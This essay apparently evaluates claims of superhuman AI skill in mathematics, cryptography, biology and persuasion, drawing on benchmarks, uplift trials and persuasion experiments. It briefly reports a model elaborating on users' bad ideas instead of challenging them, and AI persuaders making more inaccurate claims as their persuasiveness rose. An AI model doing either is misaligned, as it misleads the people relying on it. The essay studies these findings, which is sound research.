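Linear programming means finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints, such as the cheapest delivery plan that keeps every shop supplied. The constraints form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, often in thousands of dimensions. The classic simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best corner.

In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that any corner of a d-dimensional polyhedron with n sides can be reached from any other in at most n − d steps along its edges. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample that needs about 5% more steps. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that the number of steps needed is never more than some fixed polynomial in n and d. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists disagreed about whether this conjecture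 was true and that most would not have bet either way.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a 57-page disproof with a Lean certificate. The proof constructs polyhedra whose shortest paths grow faster than any polynomial. The smallest has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so the model can't have found the disproof by building examples and measuring their paths, as a program might have found Santos's counterexample. The model needed a general argument, although it could have tried a great many before one worked.

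The human baseline here is unusually good. In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai organised Polymath3, an open online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he led another such project in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about collections of sets. OpenAI's November release settled both conjectures. These projects come closer than most research to the cooperation that the definition of superhuman skill requires, though the participants were volunteers with other work to do.

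The same release included a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Researchers have known how to solve linear programs efficiently since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit on steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Researchers had already proved that short paths to a solution exist if each step may follow a wider set of directions than the edges of the feasible region, and an efficient way of finding those paths would have solved the whole problem. If OpenAI's algorithm turns out to build on this proof by finding such paths, the model had less left to solve than the age of the problem suggests.

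We can't yet say how original either result is. Huiberts had not read the disproof but accepted it because of its Lean certificate. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the prompt or the amount of human guidance behind the disproof.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

People trust a widely used encryption method mainly because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm.

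Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His confirmation is more informative than a search of published papers, because governments keep some cryptographic research secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, worked out the principles of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, but Britain did not reveal this until 1997. GCHQ might therefore recognise a weakness that no academic had published, though it can't rule out that another government already knew about it.

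AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the findings concern elliptic curve cryptography. This method relies on a calculation with points on a curve that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. Cryptographers have looked for shortcuts to reversing it since the 1980s, so finding a serious one would be among the strongest candidates for superhuman skill. It might even count as a new principle on the scale of novelty for software flaws.

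Outsiders cannot tell how serious the weakness is, because the companies are withholding their methods. An attack twice as fast as the best known one would be a minor technical advance, while one that recovers keys in an afternoon would be historic. Official descriptions also differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency described "a significant threat" on 2 December but, in a joint statement with two other agencies that day, found no immediate and widespread one.

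The secrecy also makes it hard to interpret two companies finding weaknesses. If they worked independently, luck would be a poor explanation, because two models that each had a 5% chance of finding the same weakness would both find it only one time in 400. But the New York Times reported that Anthropic made its discovery in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If OpenAI's researchers had heard that there was something to find, they had a valuable hint, as Semgrep's models did when Semgrep told them which function to read. The companies say they worked separately, but they have not published exact dates.

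### How many attempts?

The case for superhuman skill is that these results surpass what the best people achieved with years to think and strong incentives to succeed. The main alternative is that the models have no more depth than ordinary experts, but have read far more than any person, don't tire, and can try thousands of ideas on thousands of problems. To decide between these explanations, we need to know how many attempts the models made.

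Suppose people have made m serious attempts at a problem and all have failed. A machine then makes n attempts, each with the same chance of success as theirs. If we assume that, before any attempts, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability that the machine succeeds at least once is n / (n + m + 1). After 10,000 human failures, the probability of at least one success in 100 machine attempts is about 1%, so a success would be strong evidence that the machine's attempts were better. With 10,000 machine attempts, the probability rises to about 50%, so a success would be only weak evidence of this.

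In OpenAI's October results, the model solved or partly solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems. If it made one attempt at each, this formula gives the same rate for a mathematician as good as those who had tried before, on problems with nine earlier failures each. Many open problems have probably had no more than nine serious attempts, so the overall rate doesn't require superhuman skill.

The results on famous problems are better evidence of skill than the total of 372. Leech and colleagues report that the results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That is at least 18%, a rate that a mathematician only as good as those who had already tried would achieve only if each problem had had just three or four earlier attempts. Problems this important have usually had far more. However, the ranking may be unreliable, and some of the 90 may be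 special cases.

For the other results, the formula can't be applied, because too much is missing.

| Result | Computing effort | Failed attempts | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | About 3,600 problems | Mostly a single prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | One in August, others unknown | Months of expert guidance |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
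| Cryptographic weaknesses | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that Anthropic's computing resources were central to the Riemann proof. A large search is possible because Lean can check each step as a model writes it, which makes searching far more efficient. But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it leads towards a proof. Someone or something still had to choose a promising direction, and Alpöge says he and Claude shared that work.

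Selection bias is a smaller problem for the Riemann hypothesis than for the others. If a company tries hundreds of famous problems and announces the few it solves, those may be the ones that suit its model. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes this point about earlier results but notes that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch.

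The formula also wrongly treats all attempts as alike. A mathematician in 1900 had none of the theory that Claude used, so the number of comparable human attempts is much smaller than the historical total. Human failures may also overlap, because people in a field learn from the same teachers and give up on the same approaches. A model with different habits could succeed where a whole field had failed, even if the model had no greater depth. That would be a real advantage, but a few unconventional human researchers might have supplied it too.

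### What disclosure would decide it

For the October results, OpenAI could publish the full list of problems, including those the model failed to solve, with the number of attempts and tokens used on each. So far it has released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. Future tests would be more convincing if the company deposited the list with a neutral body before the model started. Mathematicians could then follow the problems the model didn't solve and see how many of them people solve in the next few years.

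For the Riemann hypothesis, the dated conversations between Alpöge and Claude would be the most useful record, because they would show who proposed each important step. Anthropic could also rerun Claude from the toy problem a hundred times. If the chain of theta lifts appeared in most runs, it would reflect a dependable ability, but if it appeared only once and a checker picked it out, a large search would be the better explanation. Runs without the toy problem would show how much depended on Alpöge. All the new runs would have to use a model that had not trained on the finished proof.

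A company could also test specialists with hints, as in the proposed contest on hardened networks. Before publishing its next major proof, it could give several groups the starting point and a few months to finish the proof.

The cryptographic findings should go to a smaller audience at first. A panel of cryptographers bound to secrecy could read the attack, compare it with the published literature and examine the records of failed searches. Other experts could work on the same algorithm with a hint about which part is weak. Once the affected systems have moved to new encryption, the companies could publish everything, including when OpenAI first learned that Anthropic had found something.

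## Biology: expert scores, designed molecules and uplift trials

Finding out whether a new molecule works usually requires making and testing it, which takes time and money, whereas a proof checker can confirm a mathematical result without an experiment. Many tests of biological ability avoid experiments by asking questions with known answers.

### Specialists' own questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, with images as well as text. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists set the expert baseline by each answering a subset in their own areas. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, those experts averaged 22.1%, while Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%.

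Breadth could explain most of this gap. Even within one speciality, a virologist may have used some of the field's methods hundreds of times and others never. A question about an unusual failure can stump that virologist but be obvious to a colleague who once spent a month dealing with it. A model that has read what all of them have published has fewer such gaps in its knowledge.

If each expert had an independent 22.1% chance of answering any given question correctly, at least one of three experts would know the answer to 53% of the questions, and at least one of four would know the answer to 63%. So the model scores about as well as a group of three or four could, if the group always recognised which member was right. Real groups would sometimes choose the wrong member's answer, and what they know would overlap, so matching the model might take a few more people.

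The ceiling on capture-the-flag tests applies here too, because each question's author knew the answer. This is true even of World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's June 2026 model beat every model tested before it on three of four such knowledge tests. That is good evidence that models are still improving on these tests, but it doesn't show that they know anything virologists don't.

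Refusals also make some of these scores hard to compare. SecureBio found that on two other biology tests, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than a newly tested OpenAI model on the questions they answered. If they tended to refuse the harder questions, those scores overstate their ability.

### The 23 questions that no expert answered

BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic developed, includes questions that its human experts could not answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes 99 questions about real, noisy biological data, such as which organ a set of cells came from or which gene researchers had switched off. The answers come from verifiable facts about the data rather than a scientist's interpretation, so evaluators can grade a question even if no expert can solve it. The model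 may use standard software and databases and choose its own methods, and evaluators grade only its final answer.

Up to five experts tried each question. At least one of them solved 76 of the questions, and none solved the other 23.

| Model | 76 questions that an expert solved | 23 questions that no expert solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 36.8% | 5.2% |

Mythos Preview attempted each question five times, so its score on the 23 hard questions corresponds to 34 successes in 115 attempts. On nearly all of the 76 easier questions, it succeeded either all five times or not at all. When it solved a hard question, it typically did so in only one or two of the five attempts.

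Two models could both average about 30% on the hard questions in different ways. One has mastered seven of the 23 and can't answer the other 16, so it gets the same seven right every time. The other has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. Over five attempts, it would get one or two right on about 67% of the questions, and all five right on only about one question in 400. Mythos Preview's results look much more like the second model's.

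A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly could be making an informed guess. If its analysis narrows the possible organs to three and it picks one, it will be right a third of the time. It could also have a sound method that it thinks of in only one run out of three. The Decoder attributes the successes to luck. The transcripts would distinguish these explanations better than the score, because a guess among three organs would have about as much supporting evidence when it was wrong as when it was right. Five attempts are also too few to rule out a fairly dependable ability, since a model with a 50% chance on a question would still get exactly one or two attempts right 47% of the time.

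The experts' score of zero on these questions is misleading, because Anthropic put a question in this group only if every expert had failed it. Five experts who each had a 30% chance on a question would all fail it 17% of the time. By the formula used earlier for open problems, a new expert would have roughly a 14% chance on a question that five experts had failed, or 20% if three had failed it. So it may be fairer to compare the model's 30% with 14% to 20% than with zero. Anthropic could check this by giving the 23 questions to a second group of experts.

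The model's answers are more useful if someone can check them. If the model never solved a hard question more than twice, its 34 successes must cover at least 17 of the 23 questions, so a perfect verifier could find a correct answer among the five attempts for at least 74% of them. Without a verifier, a biologist would have five answers to each of those solved questions, and three or four would be wrong. The right answer might stand out if it came up twice and the wrong ones all differed, but if the wrong ones agreed, a majority vote would choose them.

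Any hard questions that the model solved in at least four of five attempts would be the best candidates for evidence of superhuman skill, and new experts should spend weeks on them before anyone makes that claim. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether all 23 questions can be solved from the data. It also had Mythos Preview do the consistency analysis, so someone else should repeat it.

The all-or-nothing pattern on the 76 easier questions means that the 82.6% score reflects a dependable ability and that further attempts would add little. Anthropic noticed two habits that set the model apart from the human testers, though a group of specialists could do both. The model combined the data with broad knowledge from memory, and when unsure, it tried several methods and chose the answer on which they agreed.

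### A design task with 57 human scores

Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has a test that requires participants to produce something new instead of a known answer. Participants receive a small set of RNA sequences with measurements of how well each performs some function. They must predict how well other sequences will perform, then design new ones that perform as well as possible. Dyno has never published the sequences, so a model can't have memorized them.

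Since 2018, 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning and biology have taken the test. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic gave its models two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and ran each model eight times. Mythos Preview's average score beat three quarters of the people on both parts of the task and more than 90% of them on prediction. It did not beat the best person on either part.

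OpenAI used the same 57 scores but counted its model's attempts differently. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that the best of ten submissions from this life-sciences model ranked above the 95th percentile of the human experts on prediction. *GPT-Rosalind Delivers Domain-Specific AI for Drug Discovery* reports that the model's best submission on design was at about the 84th percentile.

The best score among ten typical participants picked at random would be at about the 91st percentile on average. It would be above the 95th about 40% of the time and below the 84th only about 17% of the time. By that standard, GPT-Rosalind's prediction result is unremarkable and its design result is slightly disappointing. But this comparison assumes that the model's attempts vary as much as people do. If the attempts were much alike, choosing the best would have raised the score very little, and the model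 would be better than most of the experts. OpenAI could settle this by publishing all ten scores.

The people the models beat each worked alone for an afternoon, and the earliest of them used 2018 tools. Anthropic concludes only that Mythos Preview can match top performers on a task of this length. That would make it a very good professional that can be run in as many copies as anyone will pay for.

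### Proteins that had to work

A binder is a protein that sticks to one target protein. Many drugs work this way, as do the chemicals in a pregnancy test. Designing a binder from scratch has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026).

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview could carry out a whole protein binder design project. Shanehsazzadeh chose 16 targets and wrote about 16,000 words of instructions on how to run a design project, but not on how to approach any particular target. The models read about each target, chose where on its surface the designed proteins should bind, installed free design software, and ranked 30 designs per target. Each run lasted 24 or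 48 hours, with no human help on design decisions. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound, and the models found at least one binder for 14 of those targets. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as the usual rate today. But the average depends heavily on the choice of targets, because 72 of 90 designs bound on the best target and none of 90 on the worst. Without the three targets that produced the most binders, the rate falls to 17%.

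### The models against contest entrants

Six of the targets allow a closer comparison, because Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, had already held open contests on them and measured the entries in the same way.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (3.7%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
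| Nipah G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude's lead on the first four targets is too large to be due to chance. Shanehsazzadeh found no significant difference on the last two. Adaptyv correctly describes Claude's success rate on 15-PGDH as more than three times the earlier one, but each rate is based on only one success.

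News coverage concentrated on RBX1. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* gives Claude's success rate there as 40%, against 3.7% for the contest entrants. The 40% comes from the best of three runs, and the rate over all three was 31%, still far above the entrants' rate. Claude's top design also bound much more tightly than the winning entry. When the laboratory measured both on the same plate, Claude's design occupied half of the binding sites at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar, while the winning entry required 45 nanomolar.

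The contests were not designed as a baseline for Claude, however. Entrants included beginners as well as experts, and some teams in the TREM2 contest were AI agents. Entrants' budgets differed from Claude's and from one another's. Claude's reading list contained the results of four of the six contests, including RBX1, so it could learn from what had worked. But 98% of its designs had no close match in the main public database of protein structures, so it did not simply copy known proteins.

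Claude also had a lot of computing power. The Next Web reports that when Claude worked on one target at a time, it had up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each. Shanehsazzadeh prices that at $10,000. When a model worked on 14 targets at once, it had $50,000 in total, or about $3,600 per target. On the 13 targets that Mythos Preview tried both ways, it found an average of 8 binders per target with the smaller budget and 11 with the larger. If the larger budget alone explains the difference, the first eight binders cost about $450 each and the next three over $2,000 each. Shanehsazzadeh notes that working on one target at a time may also have helped.

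Much of the skill came from specialist software. Ten programs generated the protein shapes, and others predicted which designs would bind. Claude's own ranking picked out the successful designs about as well as those programs' scores did. On the target TREM2, a separate automated project that used just one of the programs succeeded with nine of its ten designs. In Claude's three runs on the same target, ten, nine and ten of its ten highest-ranked designs succeeded.

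Adaptyv concludes that Claude is at least as good as an expert at coordinating such tools. Shanehsazzadeh makes no stronger claim, noting that no human experts ran a matched project and that an expert with the same tools and budget might have done as well. A fairer test would include both people and the specialist software running without a language model. Kim and Romero (2026) assembled 76 design tasks with both baselines in *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*.

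The result for one target, TNFα, might be evidence of something more, because several earlier design efforts had reported no binders for it. Of Claude's 150 designs, 12 bound. These were variations on only four basic shapes, out of 92 that the models tried, and eight of the 12 shared a single shape. Three of the four shapes came from PXDesign, a program whose own developers were among those who had reported no binders. Either Claude used the program better than they did, or it searched longer, or it was lucky.

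All 12 came from Opus 4.8, and none from Mythos Preview's 60 designs. A run that tried 20 shapes, each with a four in 92 chance of working, would have no successes about 40% of the time, so luck could easily explain the difference between the two models. The models also failed completely on MBP, a bacterial protein for which people had already designed binders.

### Designing without the specialist software

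In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether a language model could do part of the specialist programs' work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed proteins using reasoning and general-purpose code, and that laboratory tests found binding to five targets.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binders, then specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a leading specialist program, had reported 19%. OpenAI's models did much better at rewriting parts of antibodies and similar proteins, which is easier because the starting proteins already bind their targets. In one set of 182 rewritten sequences, 70% bound, and in another of 272, 66% did.

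GPT-6.2's 10.9% is well below Claude's 27%, but it may be better evidence of what the model itself can do. Claude chose and ran programs built to generate protein shapes, while GPT-6.2 had to work out the shapes itself. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test, a newer, unreleased OpenAI model met the design requirements in 43.7% of cases, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialist program. If laboratory results confirm this, a general model will have surpassed a specialist program at the task that program was built for. We still wouldn't know whether the model had surpassed people, because few experts now design protein shapes without such programs.

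### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than a comparison group does without it. Developers run these trials in biology because they worry about misuse. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for help with known biological weapons and help with new ones.

In the trial Anthropic published in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training but no experience of biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write complete instructions for a difficult virology procedure that specialists had already published. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

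| Who wrote the instructions | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But the best of them still made two critical errors, so none of the instructions would have worked as written. Small differences between the groups mean little. The group with Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

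Mythos Preview made about as few errors alone as with a biologist. This suggests that the biologists added little that the model lacked, although the model had more tools when it worked alone. Its five solo attempts each contained three to five critical errors, so choosing the best of them would not have helped much.

Because specialists had already published the procedure, this trial could only show how much existing expertise the model can pass on. In a second trial, ten biologists with the same kind of training had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan something more open-ended. Expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans for the same kind of task, so the model did not make up for the expertise the participants lacked.

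Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Even a 4 would have meant only that the model matched the best experts, because the scale had no rating for surpassing them.

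The specialists agreed that the model could do weeks of reading across several fields in one session. They also found that it favoured complicated plans over simple ones, stated speculation as confidently as established fact, and elaborated on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. Their assessment describes a fast, well-read assistant with weaker judgement than a senior scientist. Companies have released stronger models since April, so the ratings might be higher now.

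Several specialists said that the model helped most with subjects they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field. Beginners would miss even more mistakes, so researchers running a trial with them have to grade their work rather than ask them how much the model helped. Beginners would have more to gain than the PhD biologists in Anthropic's trials, but even a large gain would show only that the model can supply ordinary expertise. To test for superhuman skill, researchers would have to recruit leading specialists who had failed to solve a harmless problem despite ample time and resources, and see whether they could solve it with the model's help.

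### The laboratory bottleneck

Anthropic notes that even a perfect score for a written plan in its virology trial would leave a significant gap between planning and execution, because the procedure is difficult even for experienced people. Running more copies of a model does not provide more experienced people or equipment.

It also doesn't make biological processes faster. An attacker's script can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, while Adaptyv says testing a batch of protein designs takes a couple of weeks. Suppose a design needs ten improvements, one after another, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of working. In software, the 100 or so attempts might take minutes. In a laboratory, a scientist could test dozens of candidates for each improvement at the same time, but would have to wait for the results before starting on the next improvement. At two weeks per round,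 the ten improvements would take at least 20 weeks, however many copies of the model are available.

Laboratory checks are also less conclusive than checking for a hidden flag. The two laboratories that tested Claude's proteins disagreed on 11% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Such errors matter most when successes are rare, because false positives can then outnumber true ones, just as false alarms can outnumber real flaws in a software search.

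A model can generate and score thousands of designs by computer before choosing which ones to make, but it is then searching for high scores rather than working proteins. The scores did help in Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, where about half of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 27% overall. But designs for Claude's three worst targets scored almost as high as those for some targets where it did well, so only the laboratory tests revealed the failures.

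Binding is the first and easiest property to test. As Adaptyv points out, a drug must also be stable and practical to manufacture, have the intended effect in living cells, and be safe and effective in patients. These later tests are slower and more expensive, and a design can pass one but fail the next.

Automation can loosen the bottleneck. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a laboratory, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 proposed experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that only two of the 480 plates of experiments GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. But all the results came from one protein in one production system, and the experiments still took as long as the chemistry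 required.

The bottleneck makes a success in biology harder to explain by brute force, because a model that can test only 30 designs per target cannot try everything in the laboratory. But it also means evaluators can rarely repeat an experiment. Shanehsazzadeh ran each combination of model, format and target only once, so it isn't known whether Opus 4.8 would find binders for TNFα if it tried again.

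## Persuasion: trials against ordinary people and professionals

Researchers have to test an argument to know whether it works. In a typical persuasion trial, participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that discusses an unrelated topic. Afterwards, participants rate the statement again. If agreement rises by 12 points after a persuasive conversation and by 1 point in the control group, the effect is 11 points.

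A rating given right after a conversation may reflect politeness or a passing mood. Researchers can check for this by asking participants again months later, or by seeing whether they act, for example by signing a real petition or donating money.

### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against probably the strongest human opponents in any trial so far. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers. The experts prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

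In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI systems moved people's attitudes by about 14 points on average, 6 more than the elite debaters did. They also beat the canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

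The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
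| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI restricted to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The AI's lead in these conversations looks like parallelized expertise. At human speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, so it was about as good as a very good debater and led by producing far more text. A debater would need more than eight minutes to write one of the AI's 294-word messages. Five or six debaters splitting the reply could write as many words in the usual 95 seconds, if they could coordinate. The definition of superhuman skill allows people colleagues and tools, but the debaters worked alone. They also couldn't paste in prepared passages, because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text.

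The debaters also seem to have differed little from one another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimate that true effects within a group of human persuaders have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If so, the best of the 56 debaters would typically be about 1.6 points better than the average one, still well short of the AI. The format may explain why the differences are small. If the amount of text largely decides the result, and everyone types at a similar speed, a gifted persuader can't do much better than the others.

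### Counting claims

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, the AI no longer had a significant advantage over people.

They had looked for this pattern because of an earlier, larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The study had no human persuaders. It varied the model's size, training, instructions and the information it had about the participant to find out what makes a model persuasive.

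Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training computation would add about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. OpenAI had trained two versions of GPT-4o differently after the initial stage, and their effects differed by 3.5 points even though the models were probably the same size. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

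Giving facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, and fewer than ten otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that had their developers' own final training. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes a similar result from separate election experiments, in which chatbots became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts.

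Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested a form of repeated attempts, in which a model wrote at least 12 versions of each reply. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose which one to send. Choosing among many ordinary replies made up for the lack of skill of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of leading models, perhaps because their replies varied less.

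Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Of the 466,769 claims that were fact-checked, 81% were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of well-supported ones. In the 2026 experiments, participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

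These results are better explained by faster production of familiar kinds of argument than by a new kind of influence. The evidence is incomplete, since counting and checking claims doesn't measure how original the arguments were, and a model might choose better claims as well as make more of them. But if the model chose much better claims, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters.

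### Earlier trials

Human opponents in earlier trials were mostly ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants held short debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents of each kind received demographic information about the participant. According to the summary of this trial in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants were more likely to increase their agreement with GPT-4 than with human persuaders.

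Liu, Salvi and colleagues ran their own trial with 1,242 people recruited online. Some took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, while a persuader argued for one of them. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Because persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, quiz takers who ignored them would have agreed about half the time. Compared with that baseline, Claude had nearly twice as much influence as the people did.

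Claude's lead was larger when arguing for wrong answers, with a success rate of 45.7% compared with 35.4% for people. But Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. A single conversation may therefore exaggerate a model's advantage over someone who deals with the same person repeatedly.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between models and people. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But results varied widely between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations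 with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

The 2026 experiments used newer models, live conversation and an instruction to give facts. Any of these could explain why AI now beats people by several points when earlier studies found a tie on average, so the change does not by itself show how much the models improved.

Other researchers have used campaign advertisements as the professional standard. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times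 the effect of an average political advertisement. But the conversation took about six minutes and a typical television advertisement lasts 30 seconds, so the advertisement may have had more effect per minute of a voter's attention.

### Donations, petitions and fading effects

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured real donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

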